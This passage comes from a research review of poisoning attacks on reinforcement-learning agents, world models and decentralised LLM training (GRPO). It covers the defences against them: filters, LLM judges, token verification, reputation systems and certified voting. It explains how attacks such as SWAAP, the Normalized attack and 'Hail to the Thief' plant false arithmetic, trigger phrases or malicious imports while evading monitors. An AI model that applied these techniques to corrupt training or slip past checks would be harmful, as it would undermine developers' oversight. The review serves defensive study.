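It may matter more which clean transitions TRIM drops. The model predicts those with the largest residuals worst, so it also has the most to learn from them. Without them, there is less genuine data to counteract the false states. Training on clean data with the same filter would show how much of the harm comes from losing those transitions. Individual runs again varied widely, by ±356 with TRIM, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the direction matches the earlier examples of Risky's rewards and regression, where trimming also removed genuine data and kept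 the poison.

TRIM also failed to protect the agent from the simpler attack that copied the harmful model's predictions, and the return fell from 727 to 599. This suggests that the problem doesn't depend entirely on careful tuning of the false states.

### What the attacker and the defender knew

In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture, starting parameters and training loss. The attacker also used the defender's reference model to decide how large each change should be. The defender did not tune the filters against the attack. A defender with a different reference model, trained separately on trusted data, might get larger residuals, because the attacker would have matched the wrong model's errors.

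They also tried a less informed attacker, who built the poison with a model trained only on the soccer task. The victim used a different model, trained on many tasks and with its own encoder, so the attacker had to alter raw observations instead of latent states. The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 in soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 in push. The variation was larger than either drop, so this is weak evidence that an outsider could carry out the attack. The evidence that the attack would stay hidden is weaker still, because the stealth weight was 0.1, the setting at which CUSUM had worked best.

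The attack also worked on DINO-WM, a world model that plans from images. Altering 15% of the fine-tuning transitions reduced the agent's success rate in a block-pushing task from 92% to 77%.

### Checking that a trajectory fits together

The main version of SWAAP changes a state at the end of one transition but not at the start of the next. If the defender has the transitions in order, they could compare the two copies of each state, which would reveal every false state except those at the end of a trajectory, with no false alarms. This check needs no reference model, so the attacker gains nothing by matching such a model's errors.

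*Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) describes training TD-MPC2 from a buffer of whole trajectories, so the order of the transitions can be available for this agent. A developer could also store each state only once and build the transitions from that sequence. Changing a state would then change both the transition that ends in it and the one that starts from it. An attacker could not create a mismatch between the two, but would also lose the freedom to change one without the other, which the main attack depends on.

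SWAAP has a second version for this case, which changes both copies. The false state now has to fit two predictions. Suppose the robot moves 1 metre per step and its true positions are 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0 metres. The attacker changes 4.0 to 4.2 in both places:

| Recorded step | Model predicts | Record contains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| 4.2 to 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 | −0.2 |

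A filter could look for such pairs of opposite errors. If the model's normal errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, each error here is 2 standard deviations from zero. The two errors differ by 0.4 metres, which is 2.8 standard deviations for a difference of two errors, so the pair is more suspicious than either error alone. However, a faulty position sensor would produce the same pattern.

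In humanoid-walk, this version of the attack altered 5% of the transitions and lowered the return from 868 to 784. The average residual was 0.102, compared with 0.090 for clean data in the main experiment. If the same clean average applies here and each false state affects two transitions, the attack affected 10% of transitions and raised their average residual by about 0.12, more than doubling it. The attack still worked, but the consistency check forced the attacker to leave larger residuals. Hu and colleagues give no CUSUM or TRIM results for this version.

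A defender could also predict transitions backwards. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a detector with two models trained on clean trajectories. One predicts how the state will change after an action, and the other predicts the change from the next state back to the previous one. The detector compares how well the two models fit each transition. SWAAP keeps the forward error close to normal but does not limit the backward error, so the comparison might reveal false states that a forward check misses. But the detector is designed to recognise unfamiliar conditions, not deliberate poisoning, and an attacker who knew about it could add a second penalty for the backward error.

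An independent list of actions would expose Q-Incept but wouldn't help against SWAAP. To check for SWAAP, the defender could use an independent record of the raw sensor readings, encode them again, and compare the results with the stored latent states. This would work as long as the encoder had not changed since those states were stored.

### Monitoring the model after fine-tuning

Even if the false data looks normal, the world model it produces does not. Hu and colleagues let the agents act in the actual simulated environment and measured the world model's average prediction error relative to the size of the next state.

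| Task | Error, clean model | Error, after SWAAP |
|---|---|---|
| humanoid-walk | 0.092 | 0.110 |
| dog-run | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| cheetah-run | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| push | 0.080 | 0.171 |
| stack-cube | 0.044 | 0.077 |

In all twelve tasks, the average error rose by more than three times the variation between clean runs. In dog-run, where the average residual in the data had barely changed, the error rose by about 12 times that variation. Each of these averages covers about 5,000 steps, so a developer who recorded the model's errors for that long would have had a good chance of noticing the increase. Hu and colleagues therefore do not claim that the finished model is indistinguishable from a clean one.

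They consider monitoring a late defence, because the agent may do harm before anyone diagnoses the problem. But the developer can start monitoring before deployment. The warehouse firm could run the new model on one robot in an empty aisle and keep the old model on the others until the trial ended. The trial might also reveal the lower return, at least in a case like dog-run. It would be more informative than a test on stored data, because the planner may lead the robot to states where the model is wrong and the stored data has few examples.

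A rise in error doesn't prove poisoning. In these experiments, the fine-tuning data came from the task the model had already been trained on, so the normal error was easy to establish. If the developer fine-tunes because the robot's surroundings have changed, the new model's errors may differ from the old one's for harmless reasons.

The developer also needs the right model for comparison. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) studied a different attack, in which the victim downloads a world model that already contains a backdoor. They compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones trained independently. On clean data, three of the four poisoned models had prediction errors within the normal range, and the fourth was an obvious outlier. Predictions several steps ahead drifted slightly more in a poisoned model, but the difference was visible only next to a matching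 clean model. Someone who downloads a model usually has no matching clean one, but the developer targeted by SWAAP has the model from before fine-tuning.

A monitor for backdoors also has to recognise the trigger. Riaño and colleagues applied the image-overlay test mentioned earlier to the encoder's output, and it separated triggered from clean observations perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. After they changed the attack to evade the test, the AUC fell to 0.49, and the trigger still controlled the agent in 96% of the episodes that contained it. SWAAP has not been tested against this kind of monitor.

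Comparing each prediction with what happens next depends less on a particular trigger. But as Riaño and colleagues point out, the warning comes only after the agent has carried out the first affected action. The comparison is impossible while an agent trains on trajectories generated by the world model, because those trajectories have no real next state. The agent also needs a safe action to take after a warning. A warehouse robot may be able to stop safely, but a walking robot that stops mid-step may fall.

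If the poisoning goes unnoticed, the model can generate false transitions itself. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that one compromised model can generate many poisoned trajectories for training other agents, which never received the original false data. A residual check that uses the same model as its reference would pass these trajectories because they would match the model's predictions. The survey by Wang and colleagues notes that SWAAP's experiments show harm from fine-tuning on poisoned data, but not a cycle in which the poisoning repeats itself.

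## What changes when many parties contribute the experience?

When many parties contribute, the defender often sees only what each one sends, such as a change to the policy or a finished answer. Filters on these contributions have the same weakness as filters on transitions, because an attacker can keep each one close to honest contributions. In tests, policies trained by separate groups of contributors and combined by voting resisted attacks that defeated single policies.

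### Updates and answers

Federated reinforcement learning trains one policy from the experience of many agents without collecting that experience in one place. A warehouse firm might use it if its customers refuse to share their robots' logs. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a loop of three steps:

1. A server sends the current policy to the agents.
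2. Each agent runs the policy, records some trajectories, and calculates how the policy's parameters should change to raise its return.
3. Each agent sends this change, called a policy update, to the server, which combines the updates and applies the result.

The server receives one long list of numbers from each agent and no transitions, so it can't run a range check or a residual check. A malicious agent can falsify its trajectories and calculate the update normally, or it can ignore its experience and send arbitrary numbers.

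In decentralised training of language models, each machine in the network writes completions, which are answers to prompts, and shares them with the others. Every machine then scores all the completions and trains its own copy of the model on them. The defender can read everything the machines share, but has to decide whether each completion is an honest attempt.

### Trimming extreme updates

If a server takes a plain average of the agents' updates, one agent can move the result by any amount. Robust aggregation rules limit this influence. The trimmed mean, for example, sorts the values the agents sent for each parameter, drops the c largest and c smallest, and averages the rest.

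Suppose seven honest robots send the values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter, which average 1. Three malicious robots send values chosen to lower that average, and the server drops the three highest and three lowest values it receives.

| Value sent by each malicious robot | Plain average | Trimmed mean | False values that survive trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −29.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
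| −1.9 | 0.13 | −0.475 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |

Trimming prevents the failure in the first row. But when the malicious robots send −1.9, just inside the honest range, the server drops the honest −2 and two of the false values but keeps the third. The parameter then moves in the wrong direction, although no value looks unusual. The plain average would have done better, because trimming also removes the honest 2, 3 and 4 that would have balanced the false values. The median does no better than the trimmed mean, because it is the average of the two middle values, −1 and 0.

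The damage depends on how much the honest robots' values differ. If the values ranged from 0.97 to 1.03 in the same pattern, the second attack would lower the trimmed mean only from 1 to about 0.985. Updates can differ widely when each agent learns from its own random trajectories. Averaging over more trajectories brings the robots' updates closer together, but differences remain if the robots work in different warehouses and need different changes.

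### Turning the update in the wrong direction

Earlier attacks on aggregation tried to move the combined update as far as possible from its honest value. Fang and colleagues point out that distance can be a poor measure of harm. An update twice as long as the honest one is far from it, but still points in a useful direction. Their Normalized attack instead maximises

‖ A / ‖A‖ − A′ / ‖A′‖ ‖

where A is the combined update without the attack and A′ is the combined update with it. Dividing each by its length leaves only the direction. The result is 0 if the two point the same way, about 1.4 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite.

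The attacker starts from the honest combined update, scaled to length 1, and shifts every parameter against the sign of the average honest update. A larger shift turns the false update further from the honest direction, but the server's rule may then discard it. The attacker tests shifts of different sizes against the rule, keeps the most effective one, and searches for the best length in the same way. Repeating this in every round steers the policy towards a poor solution.

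Fang and colleagues tested the attack with 30 agents, nine of them malicious. One of its targets was FedPG-BR, a rule designed for reinforcement learning. FedPG-BR rejects updates whose direction or length is far from the median, and its server also collects some trustworthy trajectories of its own. In Cart Pole, where the highest possible return is 500, the attack reduced the return under FedPG-BR from 500 to 101.4. Two earlier attacks that also try to shift the combined update did little damage to FedPG-BR. In Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, the Normalized attack reduced the return under the median rule from 219.3 to −33.3.

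Geometric median and FLAME also failed against at least one attack. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards suspicious ones and adds noise to the rest.

In these results, the attacker sees every agent's update and knows the server's rule. An attacker who saw only the malicious agents' updates did less damage, but still reduced FedPG-BR's return in Cart Pole to 242.6. Attacks that started halfway through training also worked against the rules tested.

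Some rules failed against much simpler attacks. In Inverted Pendulum, another balancing task, the malicious agents acted at random. Under the trimmed mean, the return was 152.7, compared with 1,000 for a plain average when all agents were honest.

### Letting groups of agents vote

Fang and colleagues' defence trains several policies instead of one. The server assigns each agent to a group by hashing its ID (turning it into a number with a fixed formula). Each group trains its own policy with a robust aggregation rule. To act, the finished agent runs all the policies and takes the action that most of them choose. If actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, it takes the geometric median of their outputs.

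Dividing the agents into five groups raised FedPG-BR's return in Cart Pole under the Normalized attack from 101.4 back to 500. In Inverted Pendulum, it raised the trimmed mean's return under the random-action attack from 152.7 to 1,000. The defence also worked in Cart Pole when 40% of the agents were malicious. Each group still needs a robust aggregation rule, because groups that used a plain average remained vulnerable.

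The proof for discrete actions assumes the worst about every group that contains a malicious agent. One such agent can switch its group's vote from the winning action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. In a given state, the chosen action therefore stays the same if the number of malicious agents is at most

⌊ (lead − t) / 2 ⌋

The lead is the difference in votes before the attack, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. If all five groups agree, the action is safe against two malicious agents, but if they split three to two, the proof doesn't guarantee safety against even one.

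The tests had nine malicious agents, far more than the proof covers. If the groups were equal in size and the assignment was random, those agents almost certainly reached at least four of the five groups. Guaranteeing that nine malicious agents couldn't overturn even an otherwise unanimous vote would take 19 groups, which would leave most groups with one or two of the 30 agents.

The results must therefore have another explanation, possibly that partly damaged policies make mistakes in different states. If each of five policies independently chose the right action 80% of the time, the majority would be right 94% of the time. An attacker could weaken this protection by making the policies fail in the same states, but none of the attacks Fang and colleagues tested was designed to do this.

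For continuous actions, the proof limits how far the combined action can move when n′ agents are malicious and there are K groups:

change ≤ 2w (K − n′) / (K − 2n′)

Here w is the largest distance between any group's action and the combined action before the attack, and n′ must be less than half of K. With five groups and two malicious agents, the limit is 6w. If the groups' steering angles were all within 5° of the combined angle before the attack, the attack could in theory shift the combined angle by up to 30°, so the guarantee is useful only if the groups agree closely.

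### A correct answer with unwanted text

In decentralised training, an attacker can put the poison inside an answer that earns a full reward. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) demonstrated this in *Hail to the Thief* with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models.

GRPO compares several completions of the same prompt. A simple rule scores each one, for example by giving 1 for a correct final answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. Each completion then gets an advantage:

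Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of 12 completions are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. The correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58.

Every token in a completion shares the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so it can't reward the reasoning while penalising an unwanted sentence in the same completion. If an attacker writes a correct solution that begins "All hail to the thief", training reinforces those words along with the arithmetic.

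A filter for unusual rewards won't catch a poisoned completion that is correct, because it earns the same reward as any other correct completion. Early in training, correct answers may be so rare that they are the outliers. Blagoev and colleagues argue that the model needs these completions to improve, so removing them would hurt learning.

In the main experiments, three honest machines and one malicious machine trained together for 100 rounds, so the attacker supplied 25% of the completions. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker tried to teach four behaviours:

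- writing the phrase about the thief;
- claiming that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 equals 5;
- importing a code library that the attacker might control;
- writing unnecessarily long answers, which would make the model expensive to run.

The phrase appeared in almost all of the honest machines' completions within 40 rounds. The false arithmetic attack reached a success rate of about 90%, and the code library attack reached more than 50%. The last attack more than doubled the length of the answers. Most attacks took longer to succeed on models with 3 billion parameters.

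A solution with a correct final answer can still teach a model false arithmetic. In one poisoned solution, two cartons of milk at $2 each cost $5, but the next line adds the correct $4 to the bill, so the final answer is right and earns the full reward. A model trained on such solutions may carry the false $5 into its final answer. The honest machines' accuracy dropped significantly on held-out questions that involved these sums.

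### Who chooses the prompts

An attacker's influence depends on its share of each group of completions as well as its share of the total. If a share q of a group is poisoned and earns 1 while everything else earns 0, the poisoned completions have an advantage of √((1 − q) / q). Multiplying this by their share gives a measure of their total effect on the group:

√( q (1 − q) )

This is largest when half the group is poisoned. At one fifth, it is still 80% of the maximum.

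In the arrangement Blagoev and colleagues call horizontal, every machine supplies some completions for every prompt, so a machine that supplies 25% of the total usually supplies about 25% of the completions for each prompt. In the vertical arrangement, each machine chooses its own prompts and supplies all the completions for them. An attacker can then poison half the completions for a prompt and fill the other half with gibberish that earns no reward, even if it supplies only a small part of the total. In the tests, the horizontal attack failed when the attacker's share was very low, while the vertical attack on arithmetic stayed nearly as strong.

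Honest machines also get better with training. If every completion in a group is correct, all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group, whether or not it contains poison. In the horizontal arrangement, the attacker therefore has the most influence early in training. An attacker in the vertical arrangement can keep adding gibberish so that the rewards differ.

Withholding the correct answers from the machines didn't stop the two attacks tested this way. The attacker generated several solutions, treated the most common answer as correct, and added the poison to it.

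### Checking each token

The first defence Blagoev and colleagues tested checks token probabilities. In their experiments, an honest machine always picks its next token from the 50 to which its model assigns the highest probability. When all machines have identical models, any of them can run a received completion through its own copy and reject the completion if any token falls outside the top 50.

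This stopped the phrase and the code library, which the untrained model would hardly ever produce at those points. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, probably because 5 is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also missed the long answers, because the model wrote every token in them. The attacker only selected them, by having the model write 80 completions for each question and submitting the longest correct one.

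Like other range checks, this one is applied to each value separately, in this case each token, so it can miss patterns across completions. A token ranked fortieth is possible once, but suspicious if it appears in hundreds of completions. A defender could compare how often such tokens appear with the probabilities the model assigns them, though Blagoev and colleagues did not test this.

### Asking another model to judge

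The second defence also works when the machines have different models. A separate language model, the judge, writes a criticism of each completion and then accepts or rejects the completion. A rejected completion gets a reward of 0. The judge in the main experiments was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters.

It stopped the phrase and the code library completely. The false arithmetic spread until about the fiftieth round, after which the honest machines unlearned it. The long answers still got through because they were correct and relevant. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task.

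They also measured how often different judges accepted poisoned completions and good solutions from the original dataset.

| Judge | Accepted: false arithmetic | Accepted: phrase | Accepted: good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, writes a criticism | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, gives only a verdict | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion, writes a criticism | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
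| 32 billion, writes a criticism | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most poison overall also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. Besides losing data, this can teach the model to avoid good solutions, because a reward of 0 can give them a negative advantage. The largest judge was the best at arithmetic but often failed to flag the irrelevant phrase.

The way the defence uses the judge's verdict may also increase the influence of the few poisoned completions that get through. The attack on arithmetic used the vertical arrangement, where the attacker supplies the whole group. If the judge rejects 11 of 12 poisoned completions, the one it accepts is the only one with a reward, and its advantage is √11, or about 3.3. Discarding any group with many rejections would avoid this problem but would also remove some honest data.

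The model being trained failed as a judge of the completions. It was rewarded for solving problems but not for correct verdicts, and it ended up accepting every completion. Blagoev and colleagues did not test either defence against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might add text that gets the judge to accept the completion.

### Proving how a machine produced its answer

Both defences examine the finished text. A stricter approach verifies that the right model produced it in the right way. Running the model again with the same random numbers should reproduce the text, but small differences between graphics processors can change a token and everything after it.

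*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a check that compares the model's internal state with a record supplied by the contributing machine. The record is a short code computed from the 32 largest internal values at each token, and the comparison allows for small hardware differences. The check is meant to catch machines that use an outdated or modified model. But an attacker could presumably write the poisoned text by hand, run it through the correct model, and submit a valid code, because the internal values depend on the text and not on who wrote it.

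Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, check the choice of words directly. Their system runs on an open network that pays anyone who supplies valid completions. A coordinator fixes a random number G(v) for every possible token v at every position, and the contributor must choose the token with the largest value of

log p(v) + G(v)

where p(v) is the probability that the model gives the token. The random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token wins with exactly the probability p(v). The trainer repeats the calculation with its own copy of the model and counts how often it gets the same token, ignoring positions where the choice was almost certain.

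In laboratory tests, honest machines at the usual precision matched on 98.5% to 99.4% of these tokens. A model compressed to 4 bits per parameter matched on about 85.5%. The network accepts a completion only if at least 90% match and no token is too far from the expected choice. In a training run of 158 steps, 161 accounts supplied completions with an average match rate of 97.9%. The checks stopped one contributor that was either broken or dishonest, and some of its completions had match rates of only about 58%.

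This would make the long-answer attack harder. The random numbers are fixed for each completion, so a machine can't generate 80 versions honestly and submit the longest. It can only withhold a whole group of completions and lose the payment.

An attacker can still tamper with a completion and meet the 90% threshold. A completion with 1,000 uncertain tokens can have 100 mismatches and pass, while an honest machine might produce about 20. An attacker could therefore change about 80 tokens, and changing one may be enough to make the arithmetic wrong. Fanucci and El Hassani say they have no general guarantee of detecting a forger who stays within the limits. An attacker who knows the random numbers in advance could also choose early words to influence later ones.

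However, at each position the trainer trains on the token that its own calculation selected, even when the contributor's token differs. If a contributor writes "2 + 2 = 5", the trainer will usually select 4 and train on that. The 5 stays in the text before the next token, so the model may still learn to continue from a mistake. Fanucci and El Hassani designed the method to correct for differences between machines and did not test it against the attacks in *Hail to the Thief*.

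### Judging contributors by their record

A contributor's history can reveal tampering too slight to see in one completion. Suppose an honest machine matches on 98% of tokens and a forger on 97%. In a completion with 200 uncertain tokens, the difference is about one standard deviation, too small to tell them apart. Over 100,000 such tokens, it is more than 20 standard deviations if mismatches are independent.

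The defender still has to know what the contributor's match rate would be if the contributor were honest. Machines that store the model's parameters in 8 bits matched on only 96.3% to 97.0% of tokens in the laboratory, so the forger could pass for one of them. Most contributors to the training run did not declare their hardware.

A network can also turn past behaviour into a reputation. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, tested this in federated learning for medical images. Small committees compare each contributor's update with others in the same round, checking its size and direction. The contributor's reputation R then changes to

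0.9R + 0.1 if the committee accepts the update, or 0.9R − 0.1 if it rejects it,

within limits of 0 and 1. Everyone starts at 0.5, and a score below 0.1 leads to a suspension of five rounds, which doubles each time. A newcomer is suspended after three rejections in a row, while a contributor with a perfect record who turns malicious gets six. Someone rejected in every third round would settle between about 0.26 and 0.40 and never face suspension.

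The test network had 20 contributors, four of them malicious, with different mixes of images. When there was no attack, the model's accuracy was 77.6% whether or not the defence was used.

| Attack | False updates excluded | Honest updates excluded | Accuracy with PoCQ | Accuracy without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | 93% | 0.3% | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Reverse the update | 91% | 0% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
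| Min-Max | 5% | 0.7% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 4.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| LIE | 0% | 0.1% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

The last three attacks use the honest updates to make false ones that look normal. Min-Max keeps a false update no farther from any honest update than the honest updates are from each other. Fang optimises the false update against an assumed aggregation rule. LIE, short for "a little is enough", keeps it close to the average honest update.

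Reputation did not make up for what the committees missed. LIE updates matched the committee's reference direction more closely than honest updates did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.692 against 0.226, where 1 means the same direction. A contributor who sends LIE updates earns a high reputation, so PoCQ gives their updates more weight. With four malicious contributors, these attacks did little damage, but the attacks all aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the results don't show whether a crafted update could plant a backdoor.

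Comparing contributors with one another also requires an honest majority. When eight of the 20 reversed their updates, accuracy under PoCQ stayed at 77.6%. When ten did, it fell to 13.2%, and the committees rejected 96% of honest updates.

Counting contributors is unreliable if one person can register many accounts (a Sybil attack). *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) notes that such attacks undermine defences that treat participants as independent. An attacker with a bad record could also return under a new name and start again at 0.5. Fang and colleagues' voting groups have a similar weakness if agents can choose their own IDs, because an attacker could pick IDs that place a malicious agent in every group.

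## Which defences work without identifying the bad transitions?

Some defences don't have to find false data because they limit how far it can change an agent's behaviour. A few can guarantee a minimum return if the attacker has changed few enough trajectories. Others rely on assumptions about the attack or on a small amount of trusted experience. Corrupted offline data can still cause some unavoidable loss under all of these defences, and each one reduces performance on clean data, adds computation or requires trusted data.

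### Letting separately trained policies vote

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, train many policies on separate parts of an offline dataset:

1. The defender splits the trajectories into partitions, for example 50. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a partition using only that trajectory's contents. For Atari games, the formula starts by adding up all the pixel values in the trajectory.
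2. The defender trains one policy on each partition.
3. When the agent acts, the policies vote on the action, as in Fang and colleagues' defence.

Each trajectory the attacker adds goes into a single partition, so it can corrupt only the policy trained on that partition, however plausible the trajectory looks. Suppose 34 policies vote for braking, 12 for turning and 4 for driving on. Ten added trajectories can corrupt at most ten policies. If all ten switch from braking to turning, braking still wins 24 to 22. Twelve added trajectories could reverse the result.

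An altered trajectory counts as two changes because its new contents may place it in a different partition, so one policy loses a genuine trajectory and another gains a false one. A vote of 34 to 12 is therefore safe against ten added or deleted trajectories, but against only five altered ones. A defender could avoid this double counting by assigning trajectories to partitions according to an ID that the attacker can't change.

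The vote also limits backdoors, because ten added trajectories can implant the trigger in at most ten policies. The same limit applies to removing trajectories, so a defender can use it on a dataset that may already be poisoned. If the vote on that dataset is 34 to 12 and the attacker added no more than ten trajectories, the policies would have chosen the same action without them.

However, the guarantee depends on the number of trajectories the attacker alters. In a dataset of 2,000, 1% is 20 trajectories. Altering those 20 could change 40 of the 50 policies, so even a unanimous vote would not be safe. Using more partitions adds votes but leaves each policy with less data. With 500 partitions, each policy would learn from about four trajectories.

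The vote's guarantee is especially hard to extend to scattered changes, because a trajectory with one false transition counts as much as a completely false one. BAFFLE poisons 10% of the transitions at random. In a dataset of long trajectories, that affects almost every trajectory, so the vote provides no guarantee.

### Certifying an action and certifying a return

The count above certifies one action, so the agent will brake in this state whatever the attacker does within the limit. This is useful for decisions such as braking for a pedestrian, but it doesn't guarantee the agent's performance over a whole run. If the attacker changes one unprotected action, the agent may reach states that it never visits in a clean run.

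Wu and colleagues certify a minimum return by searching the runs that an attack could cause. In the example, braking is the only possible action if the attacker changes up to ten policies. Turning also becomes possible with 12 changes, and driving on with 16. The search follows every possible action to the next state, repeats the process there, and takes the lowest return it finds as the guaranteed minimum.

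The search requires a fixed starting state, a small set of actions and an environment without randomness. It also grows quickly with the number of steps, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps give more than a million runs. Wu and colleagues therefore certified returns for only the first 400 steps of Freeway, a road-crossing game, and the first 75 steps of Breakout. They could certify full runs in Highway, a driving simulation, because these last only 30 steps.

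The table gives their results for certified actions with DQN agents. The tolerated number of changes is an average over the steps of a run, and an altered trajectory counts as two changes.

| Task | Clean return, one ordinary policy | Clean return, 50 policies voting | Changes tolerated, 30 policies | Changes tolerated, 50 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
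| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

The Freeway dataset has 121,892 trajectories, so 16.8 changes are about 0.014% of it. In Breakout, 2.1 changes are 0.001% of 209,049 trajectories. Breakout is harder to protect because the right action changes often and the policies disagree more.

The defence reduced clean return slightly in Freeway and Highway. It may have reduced it a lot in Breakout, but the ordinary policy's return varied too much between runs to be sure. Training took about 50 times as much computation in the Atari games, because each of the 50 policies trained for as long as an ordinary policy.

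Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes from several recent steps. A four-step window raised the tolerated number in Freeway from 16.8 to 17.2. In Breakout, it cut the clean return from 60 to 15 because votes from earlier steps kept the paddle moving the wrong way.

### Adding noise to training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) bases its guarantee against poisoning on differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether any one person's data is in a dataset. The technique limits how much changing one record can affect the outcome of training, so an observer learns little about that record and an attacker gains little by falsifying it.

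At each update, the defender limits the size of the change that any one transition or trajectory can make to the network, then adds random noise. The same dataset can therefore produce many different policies. Poisoning shifts the probabilities of these policies, but only by a limited amount. If returns lie between 0 and b, the average return after poisoning satisfies

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) × (J(clean) − bδ)

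Here ε and δ measure how much the poisoning can shift the probabilities. Both depend on the noise and grow with the number of changes. If the clean return is 20 and δ is negligible, the guaranteed minimum return is about 12.1 when ε is 0.5 and 7.4 when ε is 1. Most of the stronger results use a related measure that gives a tighter bound.

This guarantee covers environments with randomness and continuous actions, and it doesn't require searching through possible runs. But it applies to the average over all the policies the noisy training could produce, so a single policy could do worse.

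For individual actions, Liu and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies on the whole dataset and had them vote. The table compares this method with COPA for DQN agents, at noise levels where the two had similar clean returns. The number of changes each method tolerated is again an average, counted in trajectories.

| Game | Clean return, no noise | Clean return, with noise | Changes tolerated, with noise | Clean return, COPA | Changes tolerated, COPA |
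|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 20.1 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | 385.4 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 325.7 | 6.6 |

The noise lowered the clean return by about 17% in both games. It also raised the average number of tolerated changes to almost six times COPA's in Freeway, but only slightly above COPA's in Breakout.

Liu and colleagues report a much larger improvement for returns. They can guarantee at least half the return in Freeway with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. However, these percentages seem to refer to datasets of very different sizes. Their Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 of them. COPA's 0.008% would be about ten of the 121,892 trajectories in its original dataset. The improvement is therefore about sevenfold when measured in trajectories, not 900-fold. That is still substantial, particularly since COPA's figure covers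 only the first 400 steps.

The noisy method can also handle the case where the vote failed, an attack on 1% of 2,000 trajectories. The Half-Cheetah dataset also has 2,000 trajectories. There, adding enough noise to lower the clean return from 96.5 to 87.0 guaranteed a return of at least 48.8 with 200 trajectories poisoned, and at least 23.2 with 400. Reversing every reward in the poisoned trajectories lowered the actual return only to 68.5 with 200 poisoned and 61.0 with 400. These attacks are simple, so a better one might bring the return closer to the guaranteed minimum.

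If the attacker changes individual transitions after the data has been collected, the same minimum return is guaranteed against roughly ten times as many altered transitions as altered trajectories. In Freeway, that would be about 700 of two million transitions, or 0.035%. Zhou and colleagues' attack on rare sequences altered 1%, far more than this guarantee covers.

### Limiting the pull of each transition

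A defender who doesn't need a guarantee can use a learning rule that gives implausible or poorly supported data less weight. One option is to replace the squared error with the Huber loss:

e² / 2 if |e| ≤ κ, and κ(|e| − κ/2) otherwise

Under squared error, a transition with ten times the error pulls the estimate ten times as hard. Under the Huber loss, the pull stops growing once the error reaches a threshold κ. Suppose nine transitions imply a return of 0 and one false transition implies 100. Squared error gives an estimate of 10, while the Huber loss with κ = 1 gives about 0.11.

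This works because the false value is extreme. In the Safe and Risky example, however, where 30 of Risky's 50 recorded rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, a Huber loss with κ = 0.1 raises the estimate from 0.6 to 0.93. Like TRIM, it pulls the estimate toward the majority, which here includes the forged rewards. It also harms the estimate when there is no attack. If 10 of 50 genuine rewards are 1 and the rest are 0, the estimate falls from 0.2 to about 0.03, because the loss treats rare successes as errors.

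*ADG* (2025) describes earlier work that combines the Huber loss with quantile estimators. An agent can train several networks to estimate each Q-value and use a low quantile of their estimates, which keeps it cautious without relying on a single badly corrupted estimate. If ten networks give about 9 but one gives −50, the lowest estimate is −50, while the second lowest is still about 9.

Uncertainty weights instead reduce the influence of transitions about which the agent has little other evidence. Ye, Yang and colleagues' algorithm, which came close to the lower bound for linear tasks, uses this approach. In a simplified version, the agent estimates an action's average reward as

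w × (sum of rewards) / (w × (number of attempts) + 1)

where w is the weight, and the added 1 pulls estimates towards zero. Suppose Risky has only ten attempts and the attacker has raised its total reward from 2 to 6. With full weight, the estimate is 6/11, or 0.55, so Risky looks better than Safe. With a weight of 0.1, it is 0.6/2, or 0.3, and the agent chooses Safe. But if those six rewards were genuine, the agent would make the same choice and miss a better action.

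Other methods try to repair the dataset. *ADG* describes one that uses a sequence model to correct corrupted data repeatedly during training. *ADG*'s own method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy data back into plausible data. Any offline algorithm can then train on the repaired data. Repair can help when the corruption makes data implausible, but not against the forged Risky rewards. The defender also has to train the extra model.

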